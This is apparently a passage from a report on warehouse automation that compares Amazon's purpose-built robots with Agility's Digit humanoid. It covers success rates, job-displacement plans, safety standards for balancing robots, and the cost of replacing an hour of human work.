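| System | Form | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | Storage system | Stores goods in containers and sends them to workstations |
| Hercules | Wheeled carrier | Brings shelf units to people who pick from them |
| Titan | Wheeled carrier | Does the same with loads about twice as heavy |
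| Sparrow | Arm | Moves single items from containers into totes |
| Packaging Automation | Fixed machine | Makes a paper bag to fit each order |
| Robin | Arm | Lifts parcels from a conveyor onto mobile robots |
| Cardinal | Arm | Reads labels and puts parcels of up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms) into carts |
| Proteus | Wheeled carrier | Takes the carts to the loading dock, moving freely among people |

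None of these Amazon robots could do another's job, except for Hercules and Titan, whose jobs overlap. BTW Media warns that Amazon's total of a million robots does not mean a million robots that can fill orders by themselves.

People still do most of the picking and stowing (putting products on the shelves). A warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and new ones keep arriving, so a robot often has only rough estimates of an item's size and weight. People also notice when a box has been opened or a product has expired.

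Amazon has begun to automate picking with Vulcan, a robotic arm that senses how hard it is pushing. Vulcan works on the highest and lowest compartments, where a person would need a ladder or have to crouch. From January to March 2025, it got the item out in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. But for about 19% of requests, its software found no workable plan and passed the job to a person. If the attempts made up the other 81%, Vulcan completed about 73% of all requests. A failure can waste more than the few seconds of the attempt, because a mobile robot may have to carry the whole shelf unit to another station.

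Amazon expected to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026 and plans to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

### Stowing items in fabric shelves

Amazon has published a much fuller record of its stowing robot than any humanoid maker has of a robot at a customer's site. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse, and analyses 100,000 attempts in detail.

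The shelf units, called pods, are made of fabric and divided into bins. Elastic bands across the front keep items from falling out when the pod moves. Workers stow items in the pods more than 14 billion times a year. At the human rate measured in the study, that takes about 58 million hours, or full-time work for about 29,000 people. Because Amazon does this one task so often, it can afford to design a machine for it.

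A person checks each item and places it on a conveyor that feeds three robot cells, each with a rack that holds up to 32 items. Cameras photograph each arriving pod, and neural networks trained to see past the bands estimate the free space in each bin. The software then chooses an item and a bin that should suit each other, which is easier with 32 items than with one.

One machine turns the item to the right angle and another hooks the bands aside. The main arm's gripper has two flat paddles, each with a small built-in conveyor belt, and a thin aluminium plank that slides out. The plank pushes the bin's contents aside, and the belts feed the new item into the space. If the force sensors show that there isn't enough room, the gripper keeps the item and returns it to the rack.

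People checked the outcome of every attempt.

| Outcome | Share of 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Item not stowed, but still safely in the gripper | 9.3% |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.8% |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |
| An item was damaged | 0.2% |

The robot succeeded 91% of the time when the bin already had space and 67% when it had to push things aside.

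In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor and the 300 Amazon had designed the robots to reach. In a separate test at one cell, the robot averaged 308 with the same planning method, and 326 when a model trained on past attempts chose the items and bins. The robot can evidently reach its target speed, so stoppages or fuller pods probably explain much of the lower monthly average.

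One person feeds three cells, which together stow about 672 items an hour, 2.8 times as many as someone stowing by hand. But if the 100,000 attempts were typical, the three cells would also drop about 30 items an hour, so someone would have to deal with one every two minutes. Hudson and colleagues say that reducing such faults matters most for using the robots more widely. Their comparison with people covers speed but not faults, so it doesn't show how many fewer faults human stowers make.

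The robot could be useful without replacing human stowers. If it filled only the top rows, workers would no longer need stepladders, and Hudson and colleagues estimate that the workers' stowing rate would rise by 4.5%.

The study is also good evidence that a human shape can be a disadvantage. A person usually moves the bands and the bin's contents with one hand and inserts the item with the other. Amazon's robot uses separate machines, so one can open the bands while another collects the next item. People are still faster inside the bin, but the robot makes up most of the difference by doing several steps at once. Even a humanoid with excellent hands would have to work roughly as a person does, one item at a time.

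These success rates are well below the 99% or more that Rivière and Denain estimated for purpose-built warehouse robots. Crowded fabric bins are unusually difficult, and the stowing study counts a harmless failed attempt as a failure even if the robot succeeds later. Still, the gap suggests that 99% is not the right standard for every warehouse job. By its maker's figures, Galbot's pharmacy robot may be at least as reliable as Vulcan, though it is much slower than Amazon's stowing robot.

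### Unloading trucks and packing orders

Boston Dynamics makes Atlas, but it also makes Stretch, a robot built to unload cartons from trucks and containers. Stretch has a wheeled base and one large arm with a suction gripper. The logistics company DHL started using it in 2023. In May 2025 DHL signed a memorandum of understanding, which is not a firm order, for 1,000 more and said the robots could unload up to 700 cases an hour. DHL had used Stretch for about two years by then, whereas GXO set out its plan for up to 1,000 Apollos before that robot was in regular use.

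The start-up Ultra Robotics has taken a similar approach to packing. Its OP1 robot stays in one place and has two arms with grippers shaped like forklift prongs. Nexithon Technologies' *Ultra's $62M Bet* (2026) reports that these robots have packed more than 500,000 online orders. Customers pay by the month, as they do for Digit. An OP1 plugs into an ordinary American wall socket, so a warehouse doesn't always have to rebuild to use a robot that isn't humanoid.

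### Digit's long trial at Amazon

When Amazon announced its test of Digit in October 2023, it planned to begin with empty boxes (ABI Research's *The Watershed Moment for Humanoid Robotics?*). Amazon thought the robot's size and shape were well suited to its buildings, according to Digital Trends. In 2025 GeekWire still listed Digit as being tested for possible future jobs such as unloading trailers.

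Amazon has not announced that Digit, whose record is limited to handling totes, has moved from trials to regular work. It has since bought Fauna Robotics, which makes a humanoid about 107 centimetres tall called Sprout. But it put the company in its personal robotics group, which is working on robots for the home (*Media Monitor*). Amazon's warehouse technologies now include STARK, a robotic system for handling totes, according to Tucson Post's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands*.

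Amazon owns part of Agility and has more warehouse work than almost any other company, so it had every reason to order Digit 4 if the robot was good value there. Three years without an announced order is fairly strong evidence that it wasn't. This is weaker evidence about other companies, because Amazon has 3,000 people developing robots and automation and can design a machine for each job instead, which few other companies can do.

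### When a human shape is worth having

Whether a purpose-built machine is worth buying depends mainly on how many items it will handle. A machine designed for one task usually costs more to develop and install, but does the task faster or more cheaply. If the extra initial cost is *E* and the saving per item is *s*, the machine pays off after *E* ÷ *s* items.

If *E* is $300,000 and *s* is five cents, the machine has to handle 6 million items to pay off. At 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day, that would take under four years. But the Digits at Flowery Branch moved only about 270 totes per working day, on the simplest estimate. At that rate, a purpose-built machine would need more than 80 years to pay off.

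Those sums are invented, but they show why supporters of humanoids emphasise the tasks left between machines. One task may be moving a few hundred totes each day, and another may be clearing empty boxes for an hour in the evening. Neither justifies a machine of its own. Supporters also point to old buildings with narrow aisles, and to work that changes with the season or the client.

A gap with too little work for a purpose-built machine may also have too little for a humanoid, unless the humanoid can fill several gaps in the same shift. So far there is little evidence of one doing that. Digit has both loaded a conveyor and stacked totes at Flowery Branch, but Figure 02 did only one job at BMW. Customers have mostly used humanoids like purpose-built machines, which gives up their main advantage.

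Blue Jay is a better example for supporters of humanoids. It was a set of robot arms hung from the ceiling that combined three workstations into one. When Amazon introduced it in October 2025, it could handle about 75% of the kinds of items Amazon stores, according to Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*. Amazon shelved it in January 2026. TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026) concludes that a warehouse robot's success depends on its cost, its complexity and whether it can be deployed beyond a test site. When a company abandons a purpose-built system, much of the hardware may be useless elsewhere, but the company could move an unsuccessful humanoid to a different job if the robot could learn it.

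But a robot doesn't need a human body to learn new jobs. In December 2026 Amazon introduced FAR-1, a model with 62 billion parameters that interprets camera images, estimates distances and predicts how a scene will change. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026), it can respond briefly to a new image in under 200 milliseconds. That would allow about five responses a second, enough to recognise objects and plan but too slow to correct a slipping grip. On a test of outlining objects in images, FAR-1 scored 58.1 and Meta's SAM 3 scored 54.1. Outlining objects well is useful for a robot, but the test doesn't measure how many items one could pick in an hour.

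Amazon intends FAR-1 as a common base for robots that move around and robots that handle things. Nomagic, which makes warehouse picking robots, already uses a vision-language-action model at customers' sites. The company says it halved the number of interventions the robots caused (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). Better models will therefore help humanoids, but they will also let fixed arms and wheeled robots do more varied work. To justify its legs and human shape, a humanoid has to do something those robots can't do with the same software.

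The best evidence for humanoids would come from a building where the same robots did four or five different jobs each week for several months. The operator would need to publish the total items handled, the hours of human help and the time to teach each new job. If a humanoid could start a new job within a day, and an arm or wheeled robot took weeks to install, the humanoid could be the better purchase even if it were slower at every job.

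The case against humanoids would be stronger if a direct comparison showed a wheeled or fixed robot doing a humanoid's actual job for less, including the cost of installation. It would also be stronger if customers who tried humanoids kept giving each one a single job, or replaced them once the work grew. GXO plans to use both kinds of robot, so it could provide some of this evidence.

### The hiring Amazon hopes to avoid

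Amazon's internal plans suggest that non-humanoid robots could greatly reduce the need for warehouse workers. The New York Times described the plans in an October 2025 article, which apicciano reproduces in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers.

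Amazon executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce, which then numbered almost 1.2 million. That would halve the labour needed for each product and avoid more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

Most of the displacement would come from Amazon hiring fewer people, so it wouldn't show up as layoffs. At its Shreveport warehouse, Amazon estimated that about a thousand robots had let it employ a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have needed without automation, and it expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. Both figures depend on Amazon's own estimate of how many people the warehouse would need without the robots. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027.

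Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, gave the view of one group at the company and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It said it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but would not say how many of those jobs would be permanent. Days later it called the report "wrong" as well as "incomplete", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon denies that it plans to replace 600,000 workers with robots* (2025). Udit Madan, who leads Amazon's worldwide operations, said the company had long used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as at rural delivery depots.

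Amazon is right that a team's plan is not a company decision, and the automation team has a reason to promise large savings. But seasonal hiring is weak evidence of how many permanent workers Amazon will need in 2033. Madan's point is stronger, since new depots could offset part of the reduction in Amazon's total workforce, although they wouldn't restore the jobs lost in its warehouses.

Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told Fortune (2025) that a highly automated warehouse could still have a thousand employees or more, because more orders would bring more errors and unusual cases for people to handle. His estimate is compatible with the leaked plans, because Shreveport had about 2,000 employees and some older sites have more. Some of the remaining jobs would be better paid. Shreveport had more than 160 robot technicians, who earned at least $24.45 an hour when most staff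 started at $19.50, but they made up only about one in twelve employees. When a senior manager at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, was asked in October 2026 whether robots might eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own, he answered, "Who knows?" (IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026)).

The clearest example in the documents is a warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, with about 4,000 workers. After Amazon installs its robotic systems there, it expects the site to process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people. That would be up to 36% less labour per item. Amazon said the final headcount could change. It planned to reduce the workforce by not replacing people who leave.

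Stone Mountain also tests the claim that humanoids suit older buildings. The warehouse was five years old, but Amazon already considered its design outdated and chose to refit it for purpose-built robots instead of waiting for humanoids that could use it as it was. Amazon expected its automation programme to cost just under $10 billion and save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. A smaller company, or a contractor such as GXO whose client may leave, would find it harder to justify rebuilding a warehouse, so these companies are more likely than Amazon to become customers for humanoids.

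## Safety rules for robots that fall when power is cut

Every Digit at a customer's site so far has worked behind a barrier, partly because the robot can fall when its power is cut, so cutting the power doesn't make it safe. Adding a barrier alters the building, and avoiding alterations is a reason smaller warehouses may like humanoids.

### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

When someone presses the emergency stop on a conventional robot arm, the power cuts off and brakes hold the arm in place. This works no matter how badly the software has failed. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, so it falls without power. Brakes on its joints would not help much, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride still topples.

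If the 129-kilogram Digit 5 fell like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. The fall would release roughly 1,100 joules, as much as dropping the heaviest load it can lift from five metres. The robot would probably fold at the knees and hips, softening the blow. The load is also a hazard, since Digit 5 can work at heights of up to 2.2 metres, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026).

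Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new risk to people because Digit could fall if communication failed.

### Ways to protect people nearby

Agility's next step was a *category 1 stop*, in which a machine comes to a controlled halt before its power goes off. A separate safety computer inside Digit can intervene if the main control system makes a bad decision. For a humanoid, the safest way to stop is usually to crouch or sit first.

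Crouching takes time and requires working motors, a charged battery and a sound balance controller, which is often a neural network trained in simulation. A broken knee motor could prevent it. A robot arm's emergency stop only has to cut the power once, but a humanoid has to keep several complicated systems running until it is down.

Sensors can start the crouch before a person gets close. Suppose a robot takes half a second to recognise someone and two seconds to crouch. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second, so the person could come four metres closer in that time. A robot as tall as Digit 5 could topple another 1.8 metres towards them. The robot would therefore have to start reacting when the person was almost six metres away, even if it stopped walking at once. If someone came that close every five minutes, and each crouch and recovery took 30 seconds,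 the robot would lose a tenth of its shift. Slowing down at a distance and crouching only when necessary would save some of that time.

Another method is to limit speed and force so that a robot can bump into someone without causing serious harm. This works well for a light arm and would also make a humanoid's hands safer, but limiting motor force would not protect anyone from the weight of a falling body.

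A robot with a broad wheeled base mostly avoids the problem because it stays upright without power. Amazon's wheeled Proteus already moves freely among workers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels. Wheeled robots can still fall, since some balance on two wheels and even a stable base can tip if the robot reaches too far with a heavy load.

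The simplest method is a work cell, a fenced area that people stay out of while the robot is moving. This keeps them clear of the robot if it falls, but doesn't prevent the fall.

### What the rules cover

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains that the first part is for robot makers and the second is for the firms that install robots. The revision divides robots into two classes and specifies a force test for one of them, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who controls a robot can hurt someone with it.

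The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, came out on 29 October 2025 and has a third part for companies that use the robots. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, notes that it replaces "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" because safety depends on the whole job. An arm that can pass a sponge harmlessly may be dangerous with a knife. The standard also allows sensors and scanners to define a protected space instead of a physical fence.

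None of three existing safety standards fully covers a humanoid that has to balance while working in a warehouse. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces closed to the public. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS). By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, which national experts comment on before a wider vote.

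ISO lists no publication date for the standard. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) says in one place that approval is three to four years away, and in another that the whole process typically takes that long. The second statement is more plausible for a draft this far along, and would mean publication in about 2028.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
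|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised edition published February 2025 |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | The same, plus duties of users | Published October 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots at industrial sites | Committee draft by June 2026, with no publication date |
| ANSI/A3 TR R15.108 | American technical report on balancing robots | In preparation, with no date found |
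| US general duty clause | Hazards in workplaces generally | In force since the 1970s |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Applies from January 2027 |

Even a finished ISO 25785-1 would leave gaps. It covers only the robot itself, and ISO plans a second part on installation. It would not apply to a humanoid whose speed and direction only an operator controls. It also excludes the hazards specific to freezers, which matter to food warehouses.

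In the United States these standards are voluntary, so an employer doesn't have to wait for ISO 25785-1 before using a humanoid. Courts and inspectors may still look to the standards, however, and employers must comply with the general duty clause, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. The clause requires them to provide workplaces free from recognised hazards. A company that took down Digit's barriers today would find it hard to argue that nobody had recognised the danger, because Agility has said publicly why the barriers are there.

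### What the inspection of Digit covered

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes the barriers around Digit as about waist high. The Digits at Schaeffler work behind plexiglass. Shelton (2026), Agility's co-founder, told a US Senate subcommittee that the robots work "alongside human coworkers", but barriers separate them from those coworkers. GXO's two new sites will start with Digit 4, so they will presumably need barriers too.

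On 24 November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had passed a field inspection at an unnamed fulfilment site belonging to an online retailer or logistics firm. The inspector was a nationally recognised testing laboratory, a private body that OSHA accepts as competent to test products. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, such inspections look for mechanical hazards, electric shock and dangers in how people and the machine interact.

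Passing the inspection allowed Digit to move from work at a put wall, a set of open compartments used for sorting orders, to recycling totes. The inspection is useful evidence because an outside expert examined the robot where it was working. But the result applies only to that site, and Agility goes too far in calling Digit a "regulatory-approved asset", because OSHA recognises the laboratory but did not approve the robot. The inspection is also not evidence that Digit can work safely without barriers, since all deployed Digits worked behind them.

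### Digit 5's claim to be cooperatively safe

Agility describes Digit 5 as cooperatively safe, meaning that it can share floor space with people at a safe distance without a barrier. The robot detects people with cameras and other sensors, and can respond by stopping or sitting down. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move. The detection software runs on an onboard NVIDIA computer, so it doesn't depend on a wireless link.

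Agility is also working with FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls for machines. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld device for stopping a robot and a system that gives the robot information from beyond its own sensors. For example, a camera above a blind corner could detect someone the robot can't yet see. The robot would still need to respond safely if the link to that camera failed, or Agility would repeat the mistake it made with its early external controller.

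Nobody appears to have certified Digit 5 to work without barriers. Agility aims for a CE mark, which a machine needs for sale in the EU, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026). A laboratory could assess parts of the robot against existing standards, but it can't certify compliance with ISO 25785-1 until ISO finishes the standard.

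Agility's chief executive told McKinsey that cooperative safety was a hard problem but "we have solved it". The company still plans to check the safety system in real conditions at the first customer sites before producing the robot in larger numbers. Delivery has also been delayed. In March 2026 Agility said it was on track to deliver a cooperatively safe humanoid that year. In August, Ticong (2026) reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* that the first robots were due in December. By September, early access had moved to the first half of 2027.

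In one published balance test, Agility says it suddenly removed the floor from under Digit 5, and the robot took a corrective step and kept hold of its load. This is encouraging, but a robot that recovers from a push or a missing floor may still fall if a motor or computer fails.

Detecting people reliably enough may be harder. A common benchmark for the safety functions of industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this from experience alone with 95% confidence, Agility would need about three million hours without such a failure. Its 65,000 operating hours are about 2% of that, and they come largely or entirely from robots that could not detect people. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would reach three million hours in 150 days, but customers would have to trust the system before deploying that many.

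Engineers usually avoid this difficulty by calculating a machine's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. That works for a relay or a brake, but it doesn't work well for a neural network, which may recognise thousands of people and then miss one crouching behind a pallet in a dark coat. Agility says it will measure how often its detection fails and keep monitoring it after deployment. The company is also helping to write a separate technical specification on AI in safety systems. Shelton told the senators that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". Agility does not seem to have published that data for Digit 5.

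### Injuries and a lawsuit

There seems to be no public count of injuries caused by humanoids. Agility says other companies' robots have bumped into or struck people in demonstrations, but gives no names or details. A lack of well-documented injuries in warehouses would be weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids work there and barriers separate many of them from staff.

In the best-known lawsuit, filed in a US federal court in November 2025, Robert Gruendel alleged that Figure had fired him as head of product safety for raising safety concerns, including a warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The case is about a dismissal rather than an injury, but if his account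 of the refrigerator is accurate, falls are not the only serious danger.

Shelton also cited two papers by security researchers who found that an attacker could take over a Chinese humanoid remotely. Agility competes with Chinese makers, so it has an interest in publicising their faults. But any robot on a network faces this risk, and a fence would limit the harm an attacker could do.

### What a barrier costs

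Rent is a minor objection to walling off robots, but walls can also block aisles and force people and forklifts to take longer routes. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". Assuming he meant feet, each cell would take up about 19 square metres, and 150 would take up 2,800. At an assumed rent of $10 per square foot a year, each cell would cost $2,000 a year, or about 2% of the illustrative annual fee for Digit 5. Several robots could also share one large cell, as Amazon's wheeled carriers share a restricted floor.

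Barriers also slow each intervention, because a helper has to stop the robot, open the cell, fix the problem, leave and restart the work. If the extra steps added a minute to each of the six stops in the hypothetical hour described earlier, the robot would lose another six minutes.

The biggest drawback of keeping a robot in a cell is that it can't do work that requires sharing space with people. Pickers share aisles, packers reach for the same supplies, and people unload trucks while forklifts pass behind them. A robot behind a barrier can take part only where a person or machine brings goods to the edge of its cell. It also can't walk to another part of the building where it's needed, and that mobility is one of the main reasons to buy a humanoid instead of a fixed arm.

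Digit 5 could do only some of this work, even if its safety system performs as Agility says. It could cross a shared floor and work in a quiet aisle, but because it must keep a safe distance from people, it couldn't pack right beside someone and might spend much of its time stopped in a busy aisle. A warehouse could reserve some aisles for robots or run the robots at night, when few people are about. That would suit moving totes and restocking shelves better than picking urgent orders during the day, when people need the same aisles.

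## What an hour of robot work costs

A customer pays the monthly fee for Digit whether the robot is carrying totes or standing still while someone crosses its aisle. To compare the robot's cost with a worker's, a warehouse has to know how many hours a person would need to do the work the robot does in a month.

### From a yearly fee to a human hour

The cost of replacing one human hour is

(*F* + *S* + *M* + *C*) ÷ (*H* × *A* × *P*).

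The numerator is one robot's yearly cost: the fee *F*, supervision *S*, any maintenance *M* that the fee doesn't cover, and site changes *C* spread over the years of use. In the denominator, *H* is scheduled hours per year, *A* is availability, and *P* is pace, the robot's correct output per available hour as a share of a person's output per paid hour.

Agility's management has sketched a model for investors in which one Digit brings in about $500,000 over five years, as Nexithon Technologies reports. That is $100,000 a year, and the 1,000-robot order works out at about the same. Suppose a warehouse runs the robot for two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, and leave out every cost but the fee for now:

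- $100,000 ÷ 4,000 scheduled hours = $25 an hour;
- at 80% availability, $25 ÷ 0.8 = $31.25;
- at half a person's pace, $31.25 ÷ 0.5 = $62.50.

The 80% and the 50% are assumptions.

Customers can also buy the robot. According to Crowe, Agility's filing gives an illustrative price for Digit 5 of about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. A customer who rents pays $25,000 for deployment and then $102,000 a year. After three years, both options total about $330,000, so buying saves money only if the robot lasts longer. Over five years, buying lowers the average cost to $80,000 a year and the cost of a human hour in the example to $50.

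At least one customer has agreed to a price like this. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics: The $8,500 Question*, an analysis for the venture-capital firm Dynamo, found an order in the filing for five robots at $210,000 each. The customer was an investor in Agility, so an unrelated buyer might pay a different price. Sankar also found that Agility wrote $2.8 million off its equipment in 2025, and suspects the company was retiring older robots before they reached five years. If so, there is a real risk that a better model will make a buyer's robot obsolete.

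Site changes add about $4 to the robot's cost per human hour of work. The $25,000 deployment fee comes to $5,000 a year over five years, and floor space for a fenced cell might cost another $2,000 a year.

### What a warehouse pays a person

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*, the industry's median wage in 2025 was $22.06 an hour for people who move goods by hand and $21.49 for stock clerks and order fillers. In October 2026, the average for all warehouse staff below management, including better-paid workers such as forklift drivers, was $25.83 an hour.

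An employer also pays for insurance, leave, pensions and payroll taxes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the total for transport and material-moving jobs at $35.81 an hour in March 2026, 31% of it benefits. That group includes truck drivers, so the figure is a little high for warehouse work. If benefits make up the same share for warehouse workers who move goods by hand, the total is about $32 an hour. Agency workers cost much the same. Sankar says agencies typically add 40% to 55% to the wage, which would bring $22.06 to between $31 and $34.

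At $62.50, the robot in the example costs almost twice as much as the person.

The gap is much wider in Mexico, which matters because Agility's customer Mercado Libre has said it plans to take Digit to Latin America, according to New Market Pitch. IMCP's *Salario promedio afiliado al IMSS registra máximo histórico de 671.3 pesos diarios* (2026) puts the average wage of insured Mexican workers at 671.3 pesos a day in May 2026. If that wage is paid for all seven days of a 48-hour working week, it comes to about $5.40 an hour at 18 pesos to the dollar, or perhaps $7 with the employer's contributions. Warehouse staff probably earn less. Mexico's economy ministry, the Secretaría de Economía, puts average pay for warehouse-control workers at no more than 11,700 pesos a month even in the best-paying state, a little over half the insured average.

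For the robot in the example to match $7 an hour, its total cost would have to fall to about $11,000 a year. Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year just on servicing each robot. Labour costs in Bulgaria are between those of the two countries. They are the lowest in the EU, at €12 an hour across the whole economy in 2025 (the EU average was €34.90), according to BTA's *Bulgaria Has Lowest Labour Costs in EU in 2025*.

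### Where the robot breaks even

Doubling the hours, the availability or the pace halves the cost, and so does halving the yearly bill. The least certain input therefore matters most. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as in the example.

| Input | Plausible range | Cost of a human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $110,000 to $80,000 | $69 to $50 |
| Availability | 60% to 95% | $83 to $53 |
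| Scheduled hours | 2,000 to 6,000 | $125 to $42 |
| Pace | 20% to 100% of a person's | $156 to $31 |

Pace has the widest range of the inputs. The low end is the estimate from the Liuzhou training centre, and Figure's team of three robots came close to the high end in the livestream. Pace is also the only input that can bring the cost below $32 by itself, though only slightly.

At $100,000 a year for 4,000 hours, a robot breaks even with a $32-an-hour worker when its availability multiplied by its pace reaches 78%. A robot as fast as a person must therefore be available 78% of the time, and one that works at 90% of a person's pace must be available 87% of the time. A robot that works at less than 78% of a person's pace can't break even, however reliable it is. The next table shows the pace a robot would need to match the worker's cost at 80% availability.

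| Scheduled hours a year | $100,000 a year | $50,000 a year | $25,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | 195% | 98% | 49% |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | 98% | 49% | 24% |
| 6,000 (20 hours on 300 days) | 65% | 33% | 16% |

A half-speed robot working two shifts would therefore have to cost about $51,000 a year, or $4,300 a month. That is within the range Agility's customers appear to have been paying in early 2026, based on its revenue. Digit may therefore already be worth its price to some of them, though Agility loses money at that price.

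Sankar's result is more favourable to the robot. He calculates that a Digit at the full fee of $8,500 a month matches the cost of warehouse labour at 300 to 350 operating hours a month, or about two shifts. He used a wage of $18.38, but O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* gives $19.35 for people who move goods by hand in all industries, and warehouses pay more. With a higher wage, the robot would break even in fewer hours. But his calculation also treats an hour of the robot's time as equal to an hour of a person's. At 80% availability and half a person's pace, his 330 hours would become 825, more than the roughly 730 hours in a month. If the labour cost were also raised to $32 an hour, the robot would need about 660 hours a month, or nearly 22 a day.

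A person who costs $32 an hour and moves one tote a minute costs 53 cents a tote. New Market Pitch reports that Digit moved 66 totes an hour at a trade show in 2025. If it kept up that rate for 4,000 hours at 80% availability, it would cost 47 cents a tote, less than the person. At the average rate estimated for Flowery Branch, 91 totes per robot per working day, the full fee comes to more than $4 a tote. That low rate helps explain why GXO has had no return yet, even if it pays a much lower fee.

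Sometimes the next machine in line limits how fast the work can go. Agility's Daniel Diez said that a Digit at Schaeffler brings parts to an industrial washer faster than the washer can take them, according to Ticong. A person would have to wait for the washer too, so the robot's pace on that job is effectively 100% of a person's. That figure slightly overstates the robot's relative productivity, because a person could do something else while waiting.

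### Paying for the helper

Amazon's robot technicians at Shreveport earn at least $24.45 an hour, or about $35 with benefits. If a helper on that pay looks after *n* robots, each robot-hour costs another $35 ÷ *n*. In the worked example, each scheduled robot-hour replaces 0.4 of a human hour, so the extra cost per human hour replaced is $87.50 ÷ *n*.

Having robots do the work a person does in an hour costs $62.50 without human helpers. That rises to about $67 with one helper for every 20 robots, $71 with one for every ten, $80 with one for every five, and $150 with one for each robot. New Market Pitch reports that an Agility contractor supervises Digit on site at Schaeffler. If Agility pays the contractor, Schaeffler's bill doesn't include that cost, but before robots like this can spread widely, someone will have to pay for the supervision or the robots will have to work without it.

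In the invented example where a robot moved 69 good totes in an hour and a worker moved 89, the robot did 78% of the worker's output. On two shifts, its fee comes to $32 per human hour replaced, almost exactly what the worker costs. But the robot's stops also took up 12 minutes of a helper's time, which adds $7, or $9 per human hour replaced, and makes the robot more expensive than the worker.

Remote help could be cheaper. An operator in Mexico who earned $7 an hour and looked after a single robot would cost as much per robot as an American helper shared among five. That might appeal to Agility's customers if a robot often needs advice on what to do next. But a remote operator couldn't pick up a tote lying on the floor out of the robot's reach, so a site with only three robots would still need someone nearby to do it.

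### Testing the optimistic forecasts

Diez told Ticong's source that Agility can do hard-to-staff jobs for less than the full cost of an equivalent employee. The company wants Digit 5 to work more than 20 hours a day. At 20 hours a day, every day of the year, the robot would be scheduled for 7,300 hours. If it were available 90% of that time and worked at half a person's pace, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $30, just under the full cost of an employee. In a warehouse that opens 250 days a year, the same work would cost $44. Diez could therefore be right about a busy site that never closes, but wrong about most others unless the robot gets faster.

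Agility's Peggy Johnson told The Robot Report that the company was looking at a payback period of under two years, compared with a worker who costs $30 an hour. On the purchase terms for Digit 5, a customer would have to save $146,000 a year to recover the price in two years and pay for software and maintenance. At $30 an hour, that means replacing about 4,900 hours of human work a year, more than two full-time employees do. At a person's pace and 90% availability, the robot would need to run for 15 hours a day, every day. At half that pace, with the same availability, it would need to run for 10,800 hours a year, which is more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

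Other forecasts assume robots will become very cheap. Musk has aimed for a production cost below $20,000, and Agility expects the cost of parts for a Digit to fall from about $150,000 at launch to $75,000 once it builds 1,000 a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Sankar adds Agility's other direct costs of $15,000 to deliver and install each robot and $15,000 a year to service it.

| Parts for one robot | Agility's direct cost per year, over five years | Per human hour, in the worked example |
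|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $48,000 | $30 |
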